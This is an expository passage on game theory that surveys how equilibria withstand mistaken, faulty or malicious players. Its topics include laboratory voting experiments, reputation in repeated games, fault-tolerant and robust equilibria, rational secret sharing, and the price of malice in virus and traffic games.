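*The Paradox of Voter Participation?* (Levine and Palfrey, 2007) reports on laboratory elections between two parties. Members of the winning party each received 100 points more than members of the losing party, and in a tie everyone received the amount halfway between. Voting cost each person a random amount from 0 to 55 points. One vote can turn a defeat into a tie or a tie into a win, and either change is worth 50 points to the voter. A person should therefore vote if the cost is less than 50 times the probability that their vote changes the result.

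Individuals often broke this rule in both directions. In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, Levine argues that their errors tended to offset each other, because one person who votes too often gives others a reason to abstain. Here are the results for evenly matched parties, with the smaller party first:

| Party sizes | Equilibrium turnout | Observed turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 46%, 45% | 48%, 45% |
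| 13 and 14 | 30%, 30% | 39%, 36% |
| 25 and 26 | 24%, 24% | 39%, 36% |

Levine and Palfrey found that turnout was close to the prediction with nine voters but far above it with 51. But as predicted, turnout was higher in smaller electorates, in closer races and among supporters of the weaker party.

The offsetting effect is weak. At the turnout observed with 51 voters, a rational person would vote about 21 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in equilibrium. An excess of about 14 percentage points therefore lowers the best response by only about 3 points, so b is roughly −0.2. The good result with nine voters probably has more to do with the equilibrium turnout, which is 46 percent. Random mistakes push turnout towards 50 percent, which is close to 46 percent but far from the 24 percent equilibrium with 51 voters. Quantal response equilibrium includes this effect and fits the data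 well.

In *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, Kuo and Wang (2013) repeated the experiment with 108 students in Taiwan and did not reproduce even the result for nine voters. Each student stated the highest cost at which they would vote. With parties of four and five, turnout was 59 percent in the smaller party and 52 percent in the larger. Yet 67.2 percent of these elections ended in a tie or a one-vote margin, almost exactly the 66.6 percent predicted.

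Kuo and Wang explain the high turnout by supposing that people enjoyed winning as the underdog, and they estimate that this enjoyment was worth about 17 extra points. It would lead members of the smaller party to vote more, which would make the race closer and lead members of the larger party to vote more too. So votes can be complements between parties even if they are substitutes within the larger one.

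Individual errors matter less for welfare in some voting systems. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested "storable votes", which let committee members save votes for the decisions they care about most. The optimal number of votes to cast is hard to calculate, and participants' choices differed considerably from it, but the gains in welfare were almost exactly as predicted. Participants cast more votes when they cared more, and this seems to have been enough to produce most of the benefit.

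### When errors raise profits

Amplifying an error can leave the players better off. *Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2020) models firms that choose how sophisticated their data analysis should be, with each choice a best response to the others'. In equilibrium, the firms underestimate how sensitive customers are to prices and overestimate how well advertising works, so they charge and advertise too much. Their profits are higher than in Nash equilibrium when their actions are strategic complements and lower when they are strategic substitutes.

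Suppose two firms with no costs each sell 12 − 2p + q units, where p is the firm's own price and q is its rival's. Both charge 4 in equilibrium and earn 32. If one firm mistakenly charges 4.20, its rival responds by charging 4.05, and the mistaken firm earns 32.13, so it has no reason to improve its analysis. If both charge 4.20, each earns 32.76 at their customers' expense.

Suppose instead that the firms choose quantities, and the price is 12 minus total output. In equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm mistakenly produces 5, its rival cuts back to 3.5, and the firm that made the error again benefits, earning 17.50. But if both firms produce 5, the price falls to 2 and each earns only 10. Customers gain from the lower price, so the effect on welfare depends on whether welfare includes them.

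### Selfish and reciprocal players

Players with unusual motives can also change how everyone else behaves. Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, review evidence that a selfish minority can cause cooperation to collapse, and that a minority who care about others can lead selfish people to cooperate. The outcome depends on whether the minority gives the majority a reason to imitate it. They make the same argument about people who think only a few steps ahead, whose behaviour more sophisticated players may either copy or offset.

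In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier collusion example (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), selfish players can either amplify or offset the effect of reciprocal ones. Suppose 40 percent of people are reciprocal and feel so guilty about exploiting a cooperator that doing so is worth only 2 to them instead of 5, while the rest are selfish. If both players choose at the same time, selfish players always defect. A reciprocal player wants to cooperate only if the partner cooperates at least half the time, which is impossible when 60 percent are selfish. So everyone defects, and each pair earns 2 in total.

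If one player chooses first and the other sees the choice, a reciprocal second player repays cooperation. A first player then expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so all first players cooperate, including the selfish ones. Each pair earns 5.4 on average (6 if the second player is reciprocal and 5 otherwise), even though the players and payoffs are unchanged.

In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, groups of four repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. Contributions fell over time when members could respond to free riders only by contributing less themselves, but rose when members could pay to reduce a free rider's earnings.

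### Reputation in repeated games

Cooperation between fully rational players unravels when they know which round is the last. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the partner's rationality can prevent this. For example, the partner might be committed to tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Rational players may then cooperate until near the end. Unlike the players in Radner's approximate equilibria, they don't overlook any gains.

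The calculation is simpler for a committed player who cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Suppose each player is committed in this way with probability p and rational with probability 1 − p. Once a rational player defects, the other knows that the defector is rational, and both defect from then on.

Consider a rational player with k rounds left and no defections so far. Defecting now earns at most 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, or k + 4 in total. Alternatively, the player could cooperate until the partner defects. This earns 3k if the partner is committed. If the partner is rational, the worst case is that they defect immediately, which leaves the player with k − 1. Cooperating is therefore better whenever

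3pk + (1 − p)(k − 1) > k + 4, or k > (5 − p) / (2p).

If p is 10 percent, this holds whenever at least 25 rounds remain. In a 100-round game, rational players therefore cooperate for at least the first 76 rounds. Each can expect a total payoff of at least 76 × 3 + 24 = 252, compared with 100 if everyone is certain that both are rational. Most of this gain occurs even when neither player is committed, because rational players benefit from being mistaken for committed ones.

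The number of final rounds in which players may defect does not depend on the length of the game. For any positive p, a long enough game therefore consists almost entirely of cooperation, but for p = 0 it contains none, so the purely rational prediction is fragile. The argument needs a larger p in shorter games. With 100 rounds, it does not guarantee any cooperation if p is below about 2.5 percent.

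The result also depends on which strategy the committed player follows. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that the right kind of rare irrationality can support almost any outcome in which each player gets more than they could guarantee alone. Some of these outcomes are bad for others. For example, a monopolist that might be the type to start a ruinous price war can scare off competitors and keep charging its customers high prices.

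### Several equilibria

The formula assumes that rational players respond smoothly, but in games with several equilibria they may not respond at all until an error passes a threshold. Suppose each member of a large population plays the stag hunt with a random partner, and everyone hunts stag, which is a best response as long as at least 75 percent do so. If 20 percent start hunting hare out of habit, the rest should continue to hunt stag, so they do not amplify the error. If 26 percent start hunting hare, the rest should switch too, and the share hunting stag falls to zero, compared with 80 percent in the first case.

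### Networks

The position of a biased player matters when people respond only to their neighbours. Suppose one central player is connected to ten others, who are not connected to each other. Each rational player responds to the average change among their neighbours, and one of the eleven is biased by 10. The average changes as follows:

| b | Everyone responds to the whole group | Central player biased | Outer player biased |
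|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | −7.3 | 3.1 |

With substitutes, a bias at the centre causes the ten outer players to cut back by a total of nine times the original error, because none of them can see the others cutting back. If an outer player is biased, the central player cuts back and the other nine outer players respond by doing more. This reinforces the original error, even though their actions are substitutes for the central player's. A negative b therefore reliably offsets errors only if players respond to roughly the same total.

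### Large populations

Even when errors cancel in the average, individual behaviour may become very erratic. In *Fluctuations around Nash Equilibria in Game Theory*, Marsili and Zhang studied n firms that share a market. Firm i produces xᵢ and earns xᵢ(1 − X/n), where X is total output. (Output may be negative, meaning the firm buys instead of selling.) In equilibrium each firm produces n/(n + 1). The firms keep adjusting towards higher profits, but random errors of strength D disturb each one.

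The variance of each firm's output around the equilibrium is roughly nD, so it grows with the number of firms, but total profit falls by only about D. With 100 firms and D = 0.01, a firm's output typically differs from its equilibrium level by about 1, which is as much as the equilibrium output itself. Average output typically differs from its equilibrium level by about 0.01, and total profit falls from about 0.98 to about 0.97.

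Individual output varies so much because a firm in a large market has little effect on the price. A firm that produces 1 unit too much loses only 1/n in profit, so it has little incentive to correct the mistake. When one firm produces more and another produces less by the same amount, the price does not change, and such differences disappear slowly. The game therefore looks robust if we measure total profit or average output, but not if we measure how close each firm stays to its equilibrium strategy. If the errors are large enough (D above about 1), total profit also becomes negative.

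Marsili and Zhang also examined a version with a second equilibrium, in which firms produce less and earn much more. Random errors eventually move the group to whichever equilibrium is more stable, which isn't always the more profitable one. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of firms, because many of them must err in the same direction at once. A large group can therefore stay in the less profitable equilibrium almost indefinitely, even when the other is more stable.

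## Equilibria that withstand a fixed number of arbitrary players

Rational players can amplify or offset other players' errors only if they have some idea what those errors will be, and they have no idea what arbitrary players will do. Computer scientists face the same problem with faulty machines, so they assume only a limit on the number of faulty machines and look for a design that works whatever those machines do. Game theorists have borrowed this approach.

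### Fault-tolerant equilibrium

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, imagines a planner who emails every player a recommended action. Up to k players may miss the email, misunderstand it or ignore it, and nobody knows who they are. The recommendations form a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium if every player does best to follow them whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do, as long as everyone else follows them too. In symbols, for every player i, every set of at most k other players and every combination x of those players' actions,

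uᵢ(a\*ᵢ, x, a\*ᵣ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, x, a\*ᵣ),

where a\*ᵢ is the action recommended to player i, aᵢ is any alternative, and a\*ᵣ stands for the recommended actions of the remaining players. If k is 0, this is Nash equilibrium. If k is n − 1, where n is the number of players, each action must be a best response to anything the others might do.

Suppose ten hunters need at least seven people to catch a stag. Those who hunt stag get 4 each if at least seven do so and 0 otherwise, while those who hunt hare always get 3. If all ten plan to hunt stag and three fail to turn up, the other seven still get 4. If four fail to turn up, the rest would do better to hunt hare. Everyone hunting stag is therefore 3-fault-tolerant but not 4-fault-tolerant. Everyone hunting hare is 5-fault-tolerant, because a hunter would want to switch to stag only if at least six others were hunting it. Kalai and Kalai define an equilibrium's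 index as the largest k for which it is k-fault-tolerant.

Fault tolerance can also rule out bad equilibria. Suppose five committee members all want a proposal to pass, and three yes votes are enough. Everyone voting no is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not 2-fault-tolerant, because if two faulty members vote yes, a third member can pass the proposal by switching to yes. Everyone voting yes is fault-tolerant, because voting yes is a best response whatever the others do. *Direct Implementation* describes a mechanism with several equilibria, of which only the one where everybody tells the truth passes the same test, provided there are at least five players and they dislike white lies.

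Eliaz asked which collective decisions a planner can bring about when some participants are faulty. The outcome must be right even if up to k of the n players don't follow the planner's recommendations. Eliaz proved that this is possible for any decision rule that meets two conditions, as long as there are at least three players and k < n/2 − 1. This bound means that all the faulty players plus one honest player make up less than half of the group. Under this bound, the smallest group that can tolerate one faulty player has five members.

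The faulty players need not be making mistakes. Eliaz mentions an Israeli election in which Arab voters preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed home to punish Barak, so their ranking of the candidates did not predict what they did.

### Coalitions and immunity

A fault-tolerant equilibrium protects a player's strategy but not the player's payoff. The honest bidder in the earlier sealed auction, for example, still bids optimally when the rival overbids, but earns nothing. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, added protection for payoffs and protection against collusion:

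- An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that benefits any of its members.
- It is t-immune if no group of up to t players can lower anyone else's payoff by deviating.
- It is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, whatever up to t other players do.

The 2006 paper's formula for the last definition omits immunity, although the text makes clear that it was intended. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) adds it, and also studies a weaker form of resilience, which a deviation violates only if every member of the coalition gains.

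| Equilibrium | Still a best response if one other player is faulty? | 1-immune? | 2-resilient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bids in the sealed auction | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone staying at the bargaining table | No | No | Yes |
| Both defecting in a prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two hunters both hunting hare | No | Yes | No |

At the bargaining table, players never gain by leaving, but a single departure hurts everyone who stays. The prisoner's dilemma is the opposite case, since a player who stops defecting helps the other. Neither can hurt the other by deviating, but both would gain by switching to cooperation together. In the auction, both bidders would gain by tossing a coin and letting the winner have the object for free, which would give them 5 and 3 on average instead of 4 and 0.

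With ten hunters, the equilibrium in which everyone hunts hare is 9-immune, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do. It is also 6-resilient, since it takes seven people to catch a stag. But it is not (4,3)-robust, because if three faulty hunters go after the stag, a coalition of four can join them and gain.

### Sharing a secret among selfish players

Robust equilibria do exist in some useful games, and the best-known example comes from cryptography. Any m points determine a polynomial of degree m − 1. In Adi Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, a dealer picks a random polynomial f of that degree whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives player i the share f(i). Any m players can pool their shares and work out the secret, but m − 1 of them learn nothing. If m is 2, for instance, f is a straight line. Shares of f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 13 reveal that f(0) is 7, whereas a line through only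 one of those points could have any value at 0. (The actual scheme uses arithmetic in a finite field.)

Selfish players may refuse to pool their shares of a secret. Suppose three players need all three shares to learn the secret, and each gets 3 if everyone learns it, 5 if only that player does, and 0 if nobody does. If they reveal their shares simultaneously, a player who holds back while the other two reveal sees their shares and gets 5. Everyone therefore holds back. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, showed that no procedure with a fixed running time solves this problem, but that randomised procedures can.

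In the version by Abraham and colleagues, a trusted mediator secretly tosses a coin in each round. On heads, the mediator deals new shares of the real secret, and on tails, shares of a dummy secret, 0, which everyone knows is not the real one. The players then reveal their shares. If they find the dummy, they go on to another round, but if anyone holds back, they all stop for good. A player who holds back gets 5 on heads and 0 on tails, or 2.5 on average, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. More generally, if the real shares come with probability α, holding back yields 5α on average, so α can be at most 3/5. The same reasoning applies to a coalition of all but one of the players, because it still lacks the last share.

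The players can also replace the mediator with multiparty computation, which lets a group compute a result from private information without revealing that information. Each player splits their input into shares and distributes them among the players. To add two secrets, each player adds their shares of the two, which gives them a share of the sum. Multiplication takes more messages but also produces shares of the result. The players can carry out a whole calculation this way and reveal only the answer, such as which of two millionaires is richer.

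This works only if players would give honest inputs to a trusted mediator. Suppose each player has a 0 or a 1, and the group wants to know whether the total is odd. A player who lies about their number gives everyone else the wrong answer but can reverse it to get the right one.

### How many players the theorems require

Faulty players may also send false shares. Suppose up to k + t of the n players lie. The secret stays hidden from them only if m > k + t. To correct the lies, the others look for a polynomial of degree m − 1 that matches at least n − (k + t) of the reported values. Any two such polynomials agree at n − 2(k + t) points or more, so they must be identical if n − 2(k + t) ≥ m. Since m > k + t, this condition requires n > 3(k + t).

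The table gives the conditions under which players can replace a mediator by talking privately among themselves and keep the equilibrium (k,t)-robust. Smaller groups can do this with extra help. "Approximately" means that a player may gain up to some small ε by deviating.

| Condition | Smallest n if k = 1, t = 2 | Extra help | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | 10 | None | Exactly |
| n > 2k + 3t | 9 | Known payoffs and a punishment | Exactly |
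| n > 2k + 2t | 7 | Broadcasting to everyone at once | Approximately |
| n > k + 3t | 8 | Cryptography | Approximately |
| n > k + t | 4 | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | Approximately |

A punishment is a strategy that makes everyone worse off than in the equilibrium, even if up to k + t players do not use it. In secret sharing, the players punish by refusing to continue. The threat of punishment deters rational players, who fear getting caught, but not arbitrary ones. This is why the second condition has a smaller multiple of k but not of t.

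Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved that these thresholds are tight. Whenever n is at or below one of them, the corresponding help is not enough in some game, though it may be enough in others. Several of the proofs use the puzzle about soldiers and traitors, in which the loyal soldiers cannot reliably agree without cryptography if a third or more of the group are traitors. With a mediator the puzzle is trivial, because the general sends the order to the mediator, who passes it on to everyone.

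### Why immune equilibria are rare

These theorems show how to replace a mediator in a game that already has a robust equilibrium, but many games have none. Halpern notes that a robust equilibrium is guaranteed to exist only when k = 1 and t = 0, which is the case of ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Immunity is hard to satisfy because it requires that no player could do anything worse to anyone else than what they are already doing. This can happen if nobody's action matters much, as when ten hunters need only seven. Otherwise, the players must already be doing each other as much harm as they can. Yu (2018), in *Does Nash Envy Immunity?*, gives an example in which two friends choose between a film and shopping:

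| | Other sees film | Other shops |
|---|---|---|
| See film | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Shop | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each friend does better by seeing the film whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to see it. But if one goes shopping instead, the other's payoff falls from 4 to 1. The only immune outcome is for both to shop, which gives each a payoff of 0.

Yu showed that every two-player game has at least one immune combination of strategies, though it may not be an equilibrium. Any Nash equilibrium of the modified game in which each player tries to minimise the other's original payoff is such a combination. Finding an immune combination is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general.

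Surprisingly, it is easier to find a combination that is both immune and a Nash equilibrium, or to show that none exists. In such an equilibrium, the first player cannot raise their own payoff and the second cannot lower it, so it is also an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in which the second player only wants to lower the first player's payoff. The same is true with the roles reversed. A computer can solve both zero-sum games quickly by linear programming and check whether they share a solution.

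Each player in a two-player immune equilibrium therefore gets exactly what they could guarantee against a hostile opponent. In the stag hunt, this guaranteed payoff is 3, so immunity rules out the equilibrium with a payoff of 4.

Requiring only fault tolerance is less restrictive than also requiring immunity. *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) looks for fault-tolerant equilibria directly by adapting the fixed-point method Nash used to prove that equilibria exist, instead of first finding an equilibrium and then testing whether it is fault tolerant.

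### Large games

In many large games, equilibria are automatically immune if a small loss is acceptable. Suppose no player's action can change anyone else's payoff by more than γ. Then t deviating players can lower another player's payoff by at most γt and raise the payoff from any alternative strategy by at most γt, so the equilibrium strategy stays within 2γt of a best response. Gradwohl and Reingold proved results of this kind for every Nash equilibrium of such games. They also showed that no member of a coalition of t + 1 players can gain more than 3γt.

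In the pandemic model with 101 people, γ is 0.01, so five faulty people can lower anyone else's payoff by at most 0.05. With 10,001 people, five faulty people can lower it by at most 0.0005. But the number of faulty people may well grow with the population. If 5 percent are faulty, the limit is about 0.05 in a group of any size. A large population also does not protect against someone as influential as the chip producer.

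Payoffs may also jump at a threshold, so one person can sometimes make a large difference. Gradwohl and Reingold studied anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many others choose each action. If the number of available actions is fixed, these games have an approximate equilibrium that tolerates a number of faulty players proportional to √n.

Randomisation helps explain the square root. Suppose 10,000 people each toss a coin to decide whether to go to a beach that becomes unpleasant with more than 5,000 visitors. The number of visitors typically varies by about 50 by chance. If five faulty people always go, the chance of overcrowding rises by only about 2 percentage points. If 100 always go, it rises by about 34 points.

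Gradwohl and Reingold found that equilibria of large games can also hold when players don't all act at the same time. This is plausible because, with many players, individual random choices mostly average out. So a player who sees what the others have done learns little that would change their own choice, unless the group is close to a threshold.

### Whether to guard against everything

Requiring an equilibrium to withstand every possible behaviour can rule out equilibria that would survive any likely mistake. Suppose ten people are at the bargaining table and each leaves by mistake once in a thousand times. Anyone who stays gets 1.98 on average, which is hardly less than 2 and far more than the 1 they would get by leaving. Yet the equilibrium is neither immune nor fault-tolerant, because a single departure would spoil it.

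Immunity also limits how far a payoff can fall but doesn't guarantee a minimum payoff. In the film game, a friend who expects 4 gets 1 if the other turns malicious, which is still better than the 0 that both get in the immune outcome. A player who wanted protection from the other's behaviour would therefore gain nothing by insisting on immunity.

Eliaz defends the stricter approach by arguing that people can make many kinds of mistake, and the planner may not be able to list them or know how likely they are. A player's reasons for following a fault-tolerant recommendation also don't depend on what they believe about the faulty players. The approach is better suited to a hijacked machine, whose attacker will look for the most damaging behaviour, than to a hunter who occasionally oversleeps.

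A designer can compromise by guarding against only certain kinds of misbehaviour. Abraham and colleagues suggest this for file-sharing networks, where the analysis might allow only for users who enjoy sharing files. These users don't harm anyone, so allowing for them is much easier than protecting against sabotage.

Even the strict approach makes one assumption about behaviour, that the number of faulty players is limited. If it takes seven of ten hunters to catch a stag, the hunt succeeds with three absent, but with four absent those who turn up get nothing. If each hunter independently fails to turn up 10 percent of the time, those who do turn up catch the stag about 99 percent of the time. At a failure rate of 30 percent, they catch it only 73 percent of the time, and their average payoff of 2.92 is less than they would get by hunting hare.

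### Minimising the gains from joint deviations

Full protection against coalitions is often impossible too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a single player can gain by defecting unless both already defect, and then the pair can gain by cooperating. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, therefore look for the outcome that gives coalitions the least to gain. They allow a mediator to coordinate the players, and choose the probability distribution π over joint actions that minimises

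max (1/|S|) Σ (expected gain of player i if coalition S deviates),

where the sum is over the members of S and the maximum is over all the coalitions under consideration and everything they could do. Because this minimises a quantity instead of requiring it to be zero, a solution always exists. Liu and colleagues average the gain over a coalition's members because they assume that members can share it among themselves.

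Their prisoner's dilemma pays each player 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator 0. In the solution, the mediator picks one player at random to cooperate and the other to defect, so each gets 0.5 on average. A player who always defects instead gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, a gain of 0.1. If both players cooperate instead, each also gains 0.1. If the solution were mutual defection, the pair could gain 0.4 each by cooperating.

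A player must decide whether to deviate before hearing the mediator's instruction. A player told to cooperate could gain 0.2 by defecting, so the arrangement is less stable if players can wait for their instructions before deciding. It also offers little protection from arbitrary players. If one player always defects, the other's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Mutual defection, by contrast, is 1-immune.

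To calculate such solutions, the algorithm sets up a zero-sum game between a "correlator", who chooses joint actions, and a "deviator", who chooses a coalition and its deviation. In each round, both add random noise to the scores and choose the action that would have done best against the other's past choices. After T rounds, the correlator's average play approximates the solution with an error proportional to 1/√T.

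The difficulty is the number of joint actions, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 players with two actions each. But if the players stand in a row and each affects only their immediate neighbours, the algorithm can consider three players at a time, with eight combinations, and then fit the pieces together. In general, the running time grows exponentially with the game's "treewidth", a measure of how interconnected the players' payoffs are. Liu and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. The running time also grows with the number of coalitions, so large games require a limit on coalition size.

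They compared their method with four standard learning algorithms, with each player learning separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard algorithms all ended in mutual defection, with a total welfare of 0.4 compared with 1.0 for the new method. In a stag hunt, the standard algorithms all settled on the worse equilibrium, while the new method found the better one. In random games, coalitions could gain much more by deviating from the standard algorithms' outcomes than from the new method's.

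The comparison favours the new method, because the standard learning algorithms do not try to deter coalitions and have no mediator. A more informative benchmark is the correlated equilibrium that minimises what coalitions can gain by deviating, while ensuring that no individual can gain. In the random games, this equilibrium did almost as well as the new method, so much of the algorithms' weakness came from which equilibrium they reached, not from the requirement that no individual should gain by deviating.

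### The frontier between exploitability and welfare

Liu and colleagues also ask how much welfare a mediator could achieve if no single player could gain more than ε by deviating. They call the answer, as a function of ε, the exploitability-welfare frontier. (Exploitability here is the largest gain available to any one player, not the sum of the gains.) For their prisoner's dilemma, it works out as follows:

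| Largest permitted gain ε | Highest welfare | How to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Both defect |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | Half the time both defect, otherwise one player chosen at random cooperates |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | One player chosen at random cooperates |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | Both cooperate |

The first 0.1 of permitted gain raises welfare by 0.6, and the next 0.3 raises it by only 0.2. Liu and colleagues proved that the frontier always consists of straight segments that never get steeper. In the stag hunt, the frontier is flat because one of the exact equilibria already gives the highest possible welfare.

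The same algorithm can trace the frontier if it considers only single players and the whole group as coalitions. The whole group's gain from deviating is the highest possible welfare minus current welfare, so giving this gain more weight pushes the solution towards higher welfare. The calculation can still be very hard when payoffs are highly interdependent. Even the value at ε = 0 is NP-hard to compute in several common types of game, including congestion games.

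The frontier shows the best a mediator could arrange, not what players will do if they ignore gains of up to ε. In the stag hunt, for example, they may still settle on hunting hare.

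## The price of malice

Immunity is only a test of whether a few deviating players can hurt anyone, and in most games they can. The price of malice measures how much harm they do. It compares the other players' costs with and without malicious players, and excludes the malicious players' own costs because they could otherwise raise the total just by hurting themselves.

### Two definitions with one name

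Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, introduced the term. For a game I with b malicious players, let C(I, b) be the cost of the worst equilibrium and O(I) the lowest cost that cooperation could achieve. Their price of malice is

max [C(I, b) / O(I)] ÷ max [C(I, 0) / O(I)],

where each maximum is over all games of a given type. The second maximum is the price of anarchy. A price of 1 means that malice does not worsen the worst case.

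Babaioff and colleagues object that the two maxima may come from different games. Suppose there are only two possible networks:

| | Lowest possible cost | Worst equilibrium, nobody malicious | Worst equilibrium, one malicious player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Network B | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The worst ratio is 2 with or without the malicious player, so the price of malice is 1, even though the malicious player doubles the cost in network B. The price of malice is useful to someone who writes a protocol for many unknown networks and wants to know how much a worst-case guarantee weakens, but it is a poor guide to any particular network.

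Babaioff and colleagues instead study one given network, in which a share ε of the traffic turns malicious. If D(ε) is the average delay of the rational travellers in the worst equilibrium, their price of malice is the limit of

[D(ε) − D(0)] / [ε D(0)]

as ε goes to zero. A price of 3 means that delays rise by about 3 percent when 1 percent of the traffic turns malicious. Total traffic stays the same, so if there is only one road, the price is zero. This definition suits an operator who knows the network, but it covers only the first few malicious travellers.

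### The virus game when nobody suspects anything

Moscibroda and colleagues applied their definition to a game about computer viruses. Each of n computers on a grid can install anti-virus software at a cost of 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through all the unprotected computers connected to it. An infection costs L. Each computer in a connected group of k unprotected computers has a k/n chance of infection, so its expected cost is Lk/n. Installing the software is therefore worthwhile only if k is more than n/L.

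Suppose the grid is 100 by 100 and L is 100, so the limit is 100 computers. In one equilibrium, every second column installs the software. Each unprotected column is then a group of 100, whose members have an expected cost of 1, the same as the software. A protected computer that dropped its software would join a group of at least 101 and pay slightly more. The total cost is 10,000, and no equilibrium can cost more, because anyone can get protection for 1. If the owners cooperated, they could divide the grid into blocks of 4 by 4 with protected lines between them, which would reduce the total to 4,624. (Other patterns do even better.)

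Malicious computers claim to have the software but do not. If nobody suspects this, the others have no reason to change what they do. The worst place for a malicious computer is in a protected column, where it connects the unprotected columns on either side. Schmid (2007), in *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*, puts all b of them in one row, so that they join b + 1 columns into one group. In the example, this gives:

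| Malicious computers | Largest connected group | Total cost to the others | Relative to no malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 201 | 10,201 | 1.02 |
| 9 | 1,009 | 19,081 | 1.91 |
| 40 | 4,140 | 175,600 | 17.56 |

The damage grows roughly with the square of b, because a larger group both catches the virus more often and has more members to infect. A measure based only on the first malicious computer would underestimate the damage from several. The first adds 2 percent to the total, and at that rate nine would add 18 percent, but they add 91 percent.

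Dabrowski (2006), in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy*, sets out the general bounds that Moscibroda and colleagues proved. With s selfish players, the price of anarchy is between (1/4)(s/L)^(1/3) and (6/√π)(s/L)^(1/3). If b is less than L/2 − 1, the price of malice is, up to a constant factor,

1 + b²/L + b³/(sL).

For 9 and 40 malicious computers, this formula gives 1.81 and 17.06, close to the figures in the table. With more malicious computers, the price is proportional to L.

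### The virus game when everyone is afraid

Suppose instead that the selfish players know how many malicious computers there are, but not where. Moscibroda and colleagues assume that these players are highly risk-averse, so each minimises the cost it would face if the malicious computers were in the worst places for it. More of them may then install the software, which also protects their neighbours.

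The effect is easier to calculate on a ring than on a grid. Take a ring of 2,310 computers with L = 110, so an owner tolerates a group of up to 21. Without malice, the worst equilibria have a total cost of 2,310. In one of them, single protected computers separate groups of 21. If one of these protected computers is malicious and nobody suspects it, the total rises to 2,353.

If everyone knows that there is one malicious computer, a group of 21 is too large, because its members fear that the computer next to them is malicious and connects them to another group. Groups of 10 are acceptable, since two of them joined by a malicious computer contain only 21 computers. If single protected computers still separate the groups, the total falls to about 1,220, including the damage that the malicious computer does. But in another equilibrium, pairs of protected computers separate groups of 20, and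 the total is about 2,210. The price of malice is calculated from the worst equilibrium, so by this measure fear would reduce the total by at most about 4 percent.

On the grid, Moscibroda and colleagues proved that the price of malice in this case is at least √π/48, or about 0.037. They call the inverse of the price the "fear factor", which therefore cannot exceed about 27, though nobody has shown that fear can reduce costs 27-fold. The lower bound on the price comes from dividing a lower bound on the worst case with malice by an upper bound on the worst case without it, and both of these bounds are loose. For b below n/(2L), the lower bound on the price is (√π/48)(1 + bL/(2s)), so the possible benefit shrinks as the number of malicious players grows.

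Schmid suggests that designers could exploit the fear factor by threatening players with malicious behaviour. But the benefit depends on players being extremely cautious. Babaioff and colleagues point out that each selfish player in this model acts as though all the malicious players were attacking them personally. Owners who thought an attack on their group unlikely would have less reason to install the software. A designer may also be able to change the network. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) studies a similar problem, in which some computers only pretend to have protection, and finds that a well-chosen network can remove all the inefficiency of letting owners decide for themselves.

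### A route that blocks every road

Malicious drivers can do much more damage if one route crosses everybody else's. Babaioff and colleagues describe a network of m parallel roads, each with one stretch where the delay depends on traffic. Links with no delay lead from the end of each such stretch back to the start of the next, so a driver can go through all m of them. A malicious driver would take this route, which a rational driver would never choose.

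Suppose there are five roads and 500 drivers, 100 on each road. If 1 percent of them turn malicious, each road has 99 rational drivers and all 5 malicious ones, or 104 in total. Traffic on every road rises by 4 percent. If delay is proportional to the square of traffic, it rises by about 8 percent, so the price of malice is 8.

In general, turning a share ε of the drivers malicious raises the traffic on each road by a share (m − 1)ε. The effect on delays depends on the relative slope of the delay function ℓ, which is the largest value of

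xℓ′(x) / ℓ(x).

The relative slope, d, is the maximum percentage by which delay rises when traffic rises by 1 percent. When traffic is at the level where this maximum occurs, the price of malice is d(m − 1). It has no upper limit, since m and d can be as large as we like. If the network contained loops, malicious drivers could go round them forever, and even a few could bring traffic to a halt.

### Braess's paradox

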